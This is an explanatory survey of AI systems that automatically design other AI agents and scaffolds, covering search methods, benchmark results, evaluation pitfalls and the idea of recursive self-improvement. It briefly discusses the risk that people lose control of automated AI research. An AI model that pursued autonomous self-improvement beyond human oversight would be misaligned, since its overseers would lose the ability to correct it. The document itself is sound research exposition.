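# AI systems that design other AI systems, and the risk of faster AI research

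## What it means for one AI system to design another

An AI system designs another when it, rather than a human engineer, works out some part of how the other system operates. That part may be the instructions the system runs on, the program around its neural network, the numbers inside the network, or the procedure that trains it. Researchers automated some of this work before large language models came into wide use. In neural architecture search, an established method by the late 2010s, a program proposes layouts for neural networks and keeps the ones that perform well. Large language models have expanded what can be automated because they can write software, including the software that turns a language model into a working system.

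The practice has also moved into industry. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes AI companies whose systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of AI, while people still set the research priorities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, describes disagreement about what this amounts to. Some people see the first stages of a self-reinforcing process, while others see a change as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Judging between these views requires knowing which part of a system the AI redesigned and whether the result helps with the next redesign.

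### A small agent and its parts

A program that answers exam questions can be built around a model, a large neural network that receives text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In ordinary use the weights don't change, and the model keeps no record of earlier questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classes a model as an agent if it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not if it runs once on its own. A program that sends the question to the model once and prints the reply is therefore not yet an agent.

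A few dozen lines of code make the difference. The code sends the question to the model three times, each time with a request to reason step by step, and collects three drafts. It sends each draft back with another instruction, to look for mistakes and return a corrected answer. Then it compares the three corrected answers and prints the most common one. The model has run six times and its weights have not changed. Everything around the model belongs to the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness: the two instructions, the order of the steps, the vote count, and a calculator or search engine if the program has one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair

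$$(\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (p, m, T, g)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts $p$ (the written instructions), memory $m$, tools $T$ and control logic $g$, which settles what runs when. In the exam program $g$ holds the loop and the vote, and $m$ is empty.

The work can also be split among several agents. One drafts, a second checks with a calculator, a third chooses, and fixed rules determine which agents send messages to which. This is a multi-agent system, even if all three agents use the same model. The boundary is loose, since one could also describe the original program as a team of drafters and checkers. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) note in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that the field had no agreed definition of an agent at the time.

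A machine has also produced the draft-check-vote pattern. Hu and colleagues had a language model write new agents for grid puzzles, and in its third round it wrote an agent that combined several drafts, a refining step and a final pooling of answers. The model built on human-made agents that the researchers had supplied, including some that refined answers and others that pooled them.

### The layers a machine can redesign

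The exam program has five layers open to redesign, and three of them leave the underlying model as it was.

| Layer | A possible change to the exam program | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reword the instruction to look for mistakes | Unchanged |
| Workflow between model calls | Vote first, then check only the winning answer | Unchanged |
| Whole scaffold code | Rewrite the program, with new tools, a memory or another way to choose an answer | Unchanged |
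| Weights of existing models | Blend the model with a sister model tuned for mathematics | New values, computed from old ones |
| Architecture and training method | Train a new model with another network layout or another training rule | New values, from training |

The scaffold code contains both the workflow and the prompts, so a method that rewrites code can make every change that a prompt-tuning method can, as well as changes that it can't. Hu and colleagues give the example of PromptBreeder, a program that mutates an agent's prompts but leaves its workflow alone, so it can never turn a single model call into a vote among several. GPTSwarm, another system they discuss, treats an agent as a graph in which each node is a model with a prompt and text flows along the edges. The search adjusts the connections, but much else, such as the use of tools, stays fixed. Code removes these limits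 in principle, because a general programming language such as Python can express any computation and therefore any agent. A search may still never reach a given design, but Hu and colleagues expect code to help there too, since language models have learned far more about programming than about any researcher's own graph notation.

According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are usually faster, easier to undo and more tied to a particular context, while changes to the weights take longer, need far more computation and alter the model's behaviour across many tasks. A person can also read a new scaffold line by line, which isn't possible with altered weights. However, a scaffold can only use what the model already knows and what its tools bring in. If the model in the exam program has learned no chemistry, writing three drafts and voting on them will still produce a wrong answer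 to a chemistry question.

Work on the weights takes two main forms. The first, model merging, makes a new model by combining the weights or layers of existing ones, with little or no further training. A program can search for the best combination. The second is work on architecture and training, which changes the layout of the network and the loss function, the formula that measures a model's error during training. Language models have already written loss functions, and Hu and colleagues cite a case in which these beat most hand-made ones.

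### Design as a search problem

Methods that work on these different layers have a common form, which Hu and colleagues break into three components. The search space is the set of designs that the method is able to express. The search algorithm picks which design to try next. The evaluation function gives each design a score. In symbols, the aim is to find

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[\,s(a,t)\,]$$

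Here $A$ is the search space, $a$ is one design in it, and $D$ is the distribution that tasks are drawn from, such as all the exam questions the program might face. The score $s(a,t)$ measures how well design $a$ does on task $t$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula gives the design with the highest average score over tasks from $D$.

The search algorithm can be as simple as mutating the best design so far. It can also use reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to high scores more likely, or a language model, called a meta agent, that reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores and writes the next one. All of these methods have to balance refining the current best design, which can leave the search stuck on a mediocre idea, against trying new ideas, which leaves each one less refined.

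Nobody can compute the average over $D$, because most of those questions do not exist yet. The search uses a sample instead, the validation set $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and ranks designs by

$$\hat{S}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a,t_i)$$

Testing designs takes many runs, even with a small sample. For their grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues used 20 validation questions and ran each agent on them five times, because a model's output varies from run to run. That makes 100 runs for each design and 2,500 for the 25 rounds of the search, not counting any repairs to faulty code. When each candidate is a newly trained model, every score also requires a training run, so the search usually has to test far fewer candidates or test them at small scale.

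The winner's validation score is nearly always too high. Suppose a search produces 25 agents of equal quality. Each can answer half of all the questions in $D$, though a different half, so on 20 random questions each gets 10 right on average. The scores vary by chance, and the best of the 25 will typically get about 14. Anyone who reports that score will claim 70 percent accuracy when the true figure is 50, and an improvement when the search has found none. Repeating the runs on the same questions does not help, because the error comes from which questions were sampled. The error tends to grow as the search tries more designs.

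The remedy is a test set, a separate group of questions that plays no part in choosing the agent. Hu and colleagues kept back 60 questions for this purpose. On 60 fresh questions, the lucky agent in the example would get about 30 right, and its apparent gain would disappear. This works only if nobody uses the test scores to choose an agent. A researcher who tests all 25 agents and reports the best result makes the same mistake again. A test set also measures performance only on the same kind of question, so a good score on unseen grid puzzles doesn't show that an agent can do other tasks.

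A search optimises whatever the evaluation function counts. If $s$ records only right answers, a slow, expensive or unsafe design can win. Hu and colleagues scored only performance and left cost, response time and robustness to later work. The quality of the score matters as much as what it covers. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work, and find that demonstrated gains follow this order. This is a difficulty for AI research as a whole, where some of the most important judgments, such as which problem deserves a year of work, have no score.

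### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. Toner and colleagues include any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, from a coding assistant that finds a bug in a training script to a hypothetical laboratory with no human staff. *ZGCM-1*, a 2026 report on an openly published model for mathematics and web search, sets out five levels of autonomy, from help with single steps (level 1) to a system that chooses its own research objectives and coordinates the work without routine human direction (level 5). The contributors placed the tasks of their own project between levels 2 and 4, a spread that a single grade for a whole laboratory would hide. They saw more room for autonomy in operational work than in design.

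The worry that people could lose control of such work goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

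Good's argument assumes a machine that surpasses people at everything, but one that surpasses them only at designing AI would be enough to start the process. Building a better successor leads to an explosion only if the gains from one generation to the next stay large enough and come quickly enough, a condition Good did not include. Economists and forecasters have since built models of whether they would.

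The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines it as a chain in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. Other definitions differ on the role of people. The AI Security Institute uses the term only for full automation with no human intervention. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI help with its own research and development, and that the improved systems then help more. By that looser standard, a company whose engineers use this year's model to build next year's has arguably begun already, and the term hardly differs from AI R&D automation. The stricter sense is distinct from AI R&D automation because it requires AI systems to build successively better ones with little or no human work.

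This sense contains two conditions, recursion and autonomy, and a system can meet either one alone. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a distributed system of agents, people, automated tests and computers could count as recursive, even without a single program that rewrites itself, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A growing share of AI labour does not prove that they do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with much the same test, in which a change must raise the system's capacity to improve and not just its performance at its task.

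In an ordinary automated search, a designer $M$ produces designs $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and so on, and $M$ stays the same throughout. In a recursive process, $M_0$ produces $M_1$, which then takes over as the designer and produces $M_2$. The grid-puzzle experiment automated a piece of AI research, but it was an ordinary search, without recursive self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. Later designs built on earlier ones through the archive, but no puzzle-solving agent took over any of the designing. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so the method could in principle improve it too, and they list this as future work.

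EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, was recursive but not autonomous. It stored its problem-solving rules as data it could edit, so it could change the rules it used to make further changes. But it could not reliably tell which new rules were good, and its success, according to Ren and colleagues, depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

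Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers in their survey study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard while people audit the results. They contrast this with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. The survey covers the leading companies' internal work, where this distinction matters most, only as far as the companies publish it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of those companies. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states: "We are not there yet."

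## A program that writes new agents in code

An algorithm called Meta Agent Search produced the agent that drafted, refined and pooled its answers to grid puzzles. Hu and colleagues wrote the algorithm to test whether a language model could design an entire agent as a Python program, including its prompts, its use of tools and the order of its model calls. The algorithm is simple, and other researchers have since rerun it with controls that the original experiments lacked.

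### One round of the search

Hu and colleagues first wrote a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine tasks, such as sending a prompt to a model and sorting the reply into named fields. With this framework, a new agent needs only one Python function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The meta agent can write any code in between, including loops, votes, tool calls and any number of model calls.

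The archive starts with agents that people designed. Chain-of-thought prompts the model to reason step by step before answering. Self-consistency generates several such answers and combines them, while Self-Refine has the model repeatedly criticize and revise its answer. In LLM-Debate, copies of the model with different roles debate for two rounds. Quality-Diversity generates answers that differ from the earlier ones and then combines them.

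1. The meta agent receives the framework, a description of the task, a list of common coding mistakes and the whole archive with its scores. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent that will score well. The reply contains the reasoning behind the design, a name and the code.
2. The meta agent reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is too similar, and looks for errors. In the second it goes through the list of common mistakes again.
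3. The program runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
4. The agent and its score join the archive, and the next round begins.

Designs with poor scores stay in the archive too, because a later design may use part of them. The meta agent receives each design's code and score, but no record of which questions the design got wrong or how. The search executes code that a model has just written, so Hu and colleagues ran that code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour.

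### What an unlimited search space costs

Code can in principle express any agent, but nearly all possible programs are useless for a reading test or a grid puzzle, and a run of Meta Agent Search tries only 25 or 30. The search can still find useful agents because the language model proposes programs that resemble ones people have written, and the framework and starting archive narrow the choice further.

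*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods with different amounts of freedom to change an agent, using five benchmarks in which the agent has to act over many steps. A method that could edit only a written skill document averaged 20.4 out of 100. It scored zero in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, because the agent needed a memory and the method could not add one. A method that could edit a fixed set of scaffold components averaged 53.9. Two methods that could rewrite all of the agent's code had the best and second-worst averages of the four, 62.6 and 40.0. An agent written by hand averaged 52.2.

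### A run on the ARC puzzles

The grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used puzzles from the easy public set with grids no larger than five by five. They required agents to write the rule as a program and gave them a tool to test it on the example pairs.

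Many later designs built on the draft-refine-pool pattern from the third of the 25 rounds. Later rounds introduced varied kinds of feedback (round 5), "experts" who each judge one trait (round 11), and simulated human feedback (round 12). None of these ideas scored especially well when it first appeared, but the best agent of the run combined them.

That agent asks GPT-3.5 for five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example pair. For each program it keeps, it requests four comments, one in the style of a human reviewer and one each from an expert on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises each of these programs three times, ranks the results by how many examples they solve, and gives the top three to a final call that writes the answer. This takes 6 model calls if none of the five programs solves an example and 41 if all of them do, compared with one for chain-of-thought.

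The published code also contains what looks like a bug. To remove repetition from the comments, the agent splits them into words and puts the words into a Python set, which deletes duplicates but also loses the order. The revising calls therefore receive feedback with its words out of order. Neither of the meta agent's reviews caught this, and the agent won anyway. Hu and colleagues argue that code makes automated designs easier to inspect than other formats. This fault is indeed visible in one line, but a person still has to read the code to find it.

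The winner solved 13.7 percent of the test puzzles, against 8.0 percent for self-consistency, the best of the hand-made agents. The gap is uncertain because the error ranges, plus or minus 3.9 and 3.2 points, overlap. Hu and colleagues also ran every agent on the 60 test questions and picked the top three by test accuracy, so the winner's score partly reflects luck that a test set is supposed to remove.

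### Reading, mathematics and transfer

The evidence is stronger on four question-answering benchmarks. Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-round search for each. DROP tests reading with questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage, and its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU covers many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. GPQA had 32 validation questions and 166 test questions, and the other three benchmarks each had 128 and 800.

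| Method | DROP (F1) | MGSM (%) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Search over prompts only | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains of 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM are too large for lucky selection to explain. With 800 questions, picking the best of 30 equally good agents by test score would add three or four points on MGSM. On MMLU and GPQA, the gains are small and the error margins overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, whereas checking can fix the kinds of mistakes it made in reading and arithmetic. Compared with prompt search, freedom to change the workflow added about 10 points on DROP and 23 on MGSM.

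The run with an empty archive tested how much the search depended on human designs. Without them, the search still produced agents that beat every hand-made agent on all four benchmarks, and on MGSM it scored 14 points higher than the search that started with them. Hu and colleagues think the human designs may have limited exploration in mathematics. The gap could also be due to chance, because their error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between searches.

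Some of the designs also worked on tasks they were not designed for. The three best mathematics agents were tested, unchanged, on other problems. The strongest scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43.6 percent for the best hand-made agent. On a harder version of GSM8K, the scores were 31.2 and 18.0 percent, and on two easier sets the lead shrank to about 3 points. On DROP, a reading test, a mathematics agent scored 71.9, above the hand-made agents but well below the agent designed for reading, which scored 79.4. On MMLU and GPQA, the transferred agents did about as well as the hand-made ones.

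The ranking of the ARC agents changed when they were moved to other models. The agent that ranked first with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below the hand-made Self-Refine at 39.3 percent. The agent that had ranked third scored 48.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5 being poor at judging its own work and needing elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. A search therefore finds a good scaffold for a particular model, and a new model may require a new search.

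GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these scores are out of date as measures of what agents can do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a scaffold that reached perfect scores with Claude Opus 5.0 on all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the old puzzles. The 2024 experiments are now of interest only for their comparison of automated and manual design.

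### Does the archive help?

Hu and colleagues present the archive as the source of progress because later designs visibly reused earlier ones. But they did not compare it with a meta agent that makes 30 separate attempts and keeps the best. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran that comparison in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They kept Hu and colleagues' models (GPT-4o as designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents), four benchmarks, 30 rounds and seven hand-made starting agents, and varied only which designs the meta agent saw before each proposal. The table gives the test score of the agent that did best on the questions used for the search, averaged over three runs.

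| Designs shown to the meta agent | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (best hand-made agent) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-made agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Results were worse when the meta agent saw the full archive of its earlier designs than when it saw none of them. Showing it only the seven best designs removed the harm but was not clearly better than showing it none. It scored 0.3 points higher on the questions used for the search and 0.7 points lower on the test questions. Most of the harm from the full archive came from one benchmark, MGSM, where the three runs varied by several points. The full archive seems to have led to many agents that barely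 worked on that benchmark. The best fifteen designs of a run averaged 22.4 percent on the search questions, compared with 39.8 percent without the archive.

El and colleagues did not test ARC. Their result is compatible with the history of that run, because later designs can borrow from earlier ones without being better than fresh attempts would have been. Using the full archive also makes each new design more expensive than the last, because the prompt grows with every round.

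A varied archive could still be useful if different agents were good at different questions, since a program could then send each question to the right agent. El and colleagues checked this by recording which questions each agent got right and comparing the records with cosine similarity. For two agents that each get 60 of 100 questions right, the measure is the number of questions both got right divided by 60. It would be 0.6 if their successes were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The designs behaved much alike, and using the best ones as models for the next made them more alike. The measure is biased, since two agents that each get 90 right will score about 0.9 even if their successes are unrelated, but a second measure that also counts shared failures showed similar trends.

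### When a designed agent pays for itself

Designing an agent is a one-time expense, but running it costs money on every question. Hu and colleagues paid about $500 for the ARC run and $300 for each of the others, mostly to test the candidates. El and colleagues asked how many questions an agent must answer to justify the design expense, judging by the cost per correct answer.

Let $C$ be the cost of the design process, $c_d$ and $c_h$ the cost per question of the designed and the hand-made agent, and $p_d$ and $p_h$ their accuracies. After $n$ questions the designed agent has cost $C + n c_d$ and given about $n p_d$ correct answers. The hand-made agent pays $c_h / p_h$ for each correct answer, however many questions it handles. The designed agent is cheaper when

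$$\frac{C + n c_d}{n p_d} < \frac{c_h}{p_h}$$

Multiplying both sides by $n p_d$ and collecting the terms in $n$ gives

$$C < n\left(\frac{p_d c_h}{p_h} - c_d\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{C}{\dfrac{p_d c_h}{p_h} - c_d}$$

provided the bracket is positive. If it is zero or negative, the designed agent never catches up.

In an invented example, the design process costs $100. The hand-made agent is right 65 percent of the time at $0.010 a question, and the designed one is right 75 percent of the time at $0.011. The bracket is then 0.01154 − 0.011, or about $0.00054, and the break-even point is about 186,000 questions. If the designed agent costs $0.012 a question instead, the bracket is negative and there is no break-even point. Accuracy is 15 percent higher in relative terms, so the designed agent can break even only if its running cost is less than 15 percent higher. The ARC winner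 falls far short of this condition when compared with chain-of-thought, because it was a little over twice as accurate but makes at least six times as many calls.

In their own experiments, El and colleagues found a break-even point at about 15,000 examples for DROP and MMLU, but only when the meta agent ignored its earlier designs. They found none for MGSM or GPQA. On MGSM, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 51.8 percent, but the designed agents made too many additional model calls to break even.

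Cost per correct answer is a harsh standard. El and colleagues say it fits best where a strong verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones, so that a user can keep sampling from a cheap agent until an answer passes. Where nobody can check the answers, accuracy has a value of its own. If each correct answer is worth $1 and a wrong one nothing, the designed agent in the example with $0.012 a question produces an extra $0.10 of value per question for an extra $0.002. It then recovers its $100 cost after about 1,020 questions.

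### Giving the designer more than a score

Hu and colleagues had suggested, as an improvement to their method, letting the meta agent read the logs of earlier runs as well as their scores. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) makes this change and applies the archive method to only an agent's memory. Its meta agent samples some of the earlier designs instead of reading them all, and studies their interaction logs before planning a new one.

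In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the designer is Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It uses ordinary command-line tools to search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate, and opens the files it needs. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. The designer can therefore access all the information without the long prompt that El and colleagues found harmful.

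To find out which information mattered, Lee and colleagues ran the search on text classification while withholding some of it from the designer. With only code and scores, the designer's median candidate reached 34.6 percent accuracy. Adding summaries written by a model barely changed the median, at 34.9 percent, but providing the full logs raised it to 50.0 percent. They also ran the control that Meta Agent Search had lacked, which was a set of independent attempts from the same starting point. These had a median of 34.0 percent and a best result of 44.2 percent, while the best candidate from the full search reached 56.7 percent, so learning from earlier designs did help in this case.

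The gains carried over to new data. On the test questions, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6 percent, against 40.9 for the best hand-designed one, and on nine classification datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1 against 70.2. In mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems improved five models, four of them new to the search, by an average of 4.7 points over no lookup, but its lead over a standard keyword search was only 1.3 points.

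Lee and colleagues' result on TerminalBench-2 is weaker evidence because they searched for a scaffold and tested it on the same tasks. The benchmark has 89 tasks, which agents carry out at a computer's command line. The scaffold they found scored 76.4 percent with Opus 4.6, and a strong hand-built one scored 74.7. They say using the same tasks for both is standard practice for the benchmark, and they checked the code for answers to specific tasks.

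Wang and colleagues object to this practice. On a corrected version of the benchmark, they tested another scaffold-search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, with three models and a limit of five attempts per task. The starting scaffold, which gave the model only a command line, solved 68.2 percent of the tasks. Sampling five solutions and letting the model pick one raised this to 72.3 percent, while using the same number of attempts to redesign the scaffold gave 67.4 percent. When the methods could use the benchmark's own tests as feedback, repeated sampling reached 82.0 percent and scaffold search 69.7 percent, although sampling has an advantage here because it can keep any solution that passes.

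A fairer test of a scaffold is whether it helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a winner and 34 for the final test. The three models averaged 63.2 percent on the final test both before and after the search. One reason may be that a capable model needs little more than a command line for this kind of work, so no scaffold would help with the tasks it still fails.

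### Agents for long interactive tasks

Scaffolds matter more when an agent has to explore and keep track of what it has learned. Wang and colleagues let models rewrite their scaffolds while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player must discover the rules by acting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and the same limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. The models wrote small tools, such as one that compares successive frames. Each redesign was for a single game, so these results don't show that a search can produce a scaffold that works on new tasks.

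ADIAS, which Jiang and colleagues built, is meant to produce such reusable agents. In tasks with many steps, a low score gives little indication of which step went wrong, and the evidence about any one fault is scattered across the records of many designs. ADIAS therefore keeps a list of faults alongside its archive. Each entry has a priority, the evidence for the fault, the repairs already tried and their results, and a status. The system marks a fault as tentatively fixed when it disappears, as confirmed fixed after two evaluations without it, and as regressed if it comes back.

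In each round, a diagnostic agent examines the logs and updates the list. A planner then picks a few faults to work on and an earlier design to start from, which need not be the latest or the highest-scoring one. The system may then rewrite any part of the agent's code, but it changes at most three components so that the effect of a repair remains visible. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the system used the list to find that the agent repeatedly wrote "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz". A version that worked from the raw archive kept returning to its best designs and adjusting their prompts, and never found the mistake.

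ADIAS averaged 78.4 on held-out tasks across the five benchmarks. The next best method, DGM-Hyperagents, a relative of the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine, averaged 62.6. Meta-Harness averaged 40.0, less than the hand-written agent, but Jiang and colleagues tested it under different conditions from those in the Meta-Harness paper. They allowed ten rounds and used the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both designer and agent. When they used GLM-5.2 in both roles, Meta-Harness's score on the customer-service benchmark, τ-Bench, rose from 43.8 to 78.1, and ADIAS's rose from 81.3 to 90.6.

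Jiang and colleagues also tested ADIAS with parts removed on three of the benchmarks, where the complete system averages 88.8. Replacing the list of faults with a raw archive lowered the average to 52.7. Extra computation does not account for the difference. For design work on τ-Bench, ADIAS used 8.1 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), well above the 4.7 million that DGM-Hyperagents used, but the raw-archive version used 7.7 million and did much worse.

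Web search also accounts for part of ADIAS's lead over rival methods. Before its first round, ADIAS searches the web for public information about the task, such as rules and common failures. The paper describes no such step for DGM-Hyperagents. ADIAS averaged 72.9 on the three benchmarks without the search, compared with 68.3 for DGM-Hyperagents, so its lead fell from 20 points to under 5. On TextCraft, ADIAS scored 61 without the search, below DGM-Hyperagents' 76.

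## Searching for the best arrangement of several agents

Meta Agent Search and ADIAS can change any line of an agent's code. A narrower kind of search looks for the best way to connect ready-made parts, such as an agent that drafts answers and another that checks them. The main doubt about the results is whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same amount of computation.

### A team as a graph

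Like GPTSwarm, many of these methods treat a multi-agent system as a graph, with model calls as nodes and messages as edges. The draft-check-vote exam program has three drafting nodes, three correcting nodes and a final step that counts the votes. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a node by four settings: the model, the prompt, the reply format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

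If messages can't travel in a circle, there are 25 ways to connect three different agents and about 3.8 million ways to connect six. That is too many to test, but these graphs are easier to search than arbitrary code. Nearly every candidate runs, whereas a new program may crash. In Yue, Zhu and colleagues' *AutoRAS* (2026), for example, a design is a string of symbols, and a compiler blocks any symbol that would make the string invalid. The parts are also known to work, so even a random combination has a fair chance of answering a question. The choices come from a fixed list, so a program can give each one a probability and adjust it by ordinary training.

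However, the search can use only what is on the list. Loops and conditions, such as "ask a third agent only if the first two disagree", are also hard to represent in a plain graph. AFlow avoids this problem by writing the edges as code, and keeps most node settings fixed.

### Tree search over workflows

AFlow builds workflows from seven operators, which are small reusable groups of model calls. They generate an answer, format it, review and revise it, combine several answers, test code, write a program, or run a custom prompt. The search can change the prompts, the operators and the code that connects them.

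It organises its attempts as a tree. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and the points that branch from it are modified versions of that workflow. Each round has four steps.

1. The program picks an existing workflow to build on.
2. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiments, makes one change to it. The model sees which earlier changes to this workflow helped or failed, along with logs of predicted and correct answers.
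3. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions.
4. It records the score and attaches the outcome of the change to the parent workflow.

The choice in step 1 has to balance improving the best workflow against trying others. AFlow picks workflow $i$ from $n$ candidates with probability

$$P(i) = \mu\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\mu)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

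where $s_i$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the best score so far, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term treats all candidates alike and the second favours high scores. With three workflows at 90, 88 and 80 percent, and scores measured in percentage points, the probabilities are about 61, 31 and 8 percent. The original blank workflow always stays among the candidates, so the search can start afresh at any time.

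Zhang, Xiang and colleagues chose the validation questions by running the blank workflow five times on a fifth of the data and keeping the questions on which its score varied most. A question that every design gets right, or that every design gets wrong, does not help rank the designs.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow's search began with a single model call and no prompt. It added an operator in each of rounds 2 and 3 and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. Accuracy fell in round 5, when the search added a reviewer that changed answers without any reasoning of its own. Without the ready-made operators, AFlow built its own voting step and still reached 93.1 percent, compared with 93.5 percent with them.

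The full test covered six benchmarks: two for reading and question answering (HotpotQA and DROP), two for Python programming (HumanEval and MBPP) and two for mathematics (GSM8K and MATH). With GPT-4o-mini answering the questions, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 percent, 4.3 points more than the best hand-made design, self-consistency with five answers, which averaged 76.0. The headline gain of 5.7 percent is the same difference in relative terms. More than half of the difference comes from MBPP and MATH. On MBPP, AFlow arrived at workflows that write and run tests, which the hand-made designs in the comparison do not do in their usual form. Some of the gain may therefore come from running code instead of from a better arrangement of agents.

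Meta Agent Search had 30 rounds in the same test, compared with AFlow's 20, but averaged 67.2, which is lower than the 72.8 of a single call to the model. This result fits the argument for a narrower search space, though a rival team ran the comparison.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), by a separate team, reports that one AFlow search of 20 rounds cost about $44. The resulting workflow can save money later if it lets a small model replace a large one. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini with its own AFlow workflow solved 94.7 percent of the problems, about one problem more than the 93.9 percent that the much more expensive GPT-4o solved with a single call. How well a workflow performs also depends on the model, as it did with the ARC agents. GPT-4o-mini solved only 90.8 percent with a workflow that AFlow had designed around DeepSeek-V2.5.

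### A probability distribution over teams

AFlow produces one workflow for a whole benchmark, so an easy sum passes through the same steps as a hard proof. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) proposed MaAS, a system that assembles a different team of agents for each question. Its design draws on neural architecture search, where researchers found that training one large network containing many smaller ones was more efficient than testing the smaller ones separately.

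The supernet has up to four layers. In each layer, a small neural network called the controller reads the question and scores every operator. The operators include step-by-step reasoning, debate and tool use. MaAS takes the highest-scoring operator, then the next, until their combined score passes 0.3, so it uses only one operator if the top score is already above 0.3. Stopping is also an option, and on two easy questions that Zhang, Niu and colleagues examined, the controller gave it probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer.

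Training looks for the distribution of teams $\mathbb{P}(G \mid q)$ that achieves

$$\max_{\mathbb{P}(G \mid q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; G\sim \mathbb{P}(G \mid q)}\,\big[\,U(G;q,a) - \lambda\, C(G;q)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question with correct answer $a$, $G$ is a team, $U$ measures how well the team answers, and $C$ is the number of tokens it uses. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the system will give up to save a token.

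Nobody can differentiate through calls to a commercial model, so MaAS estimates the direction of improvement by trial. It samples four teams for a question, runs them all and gives team $k$ the weight

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

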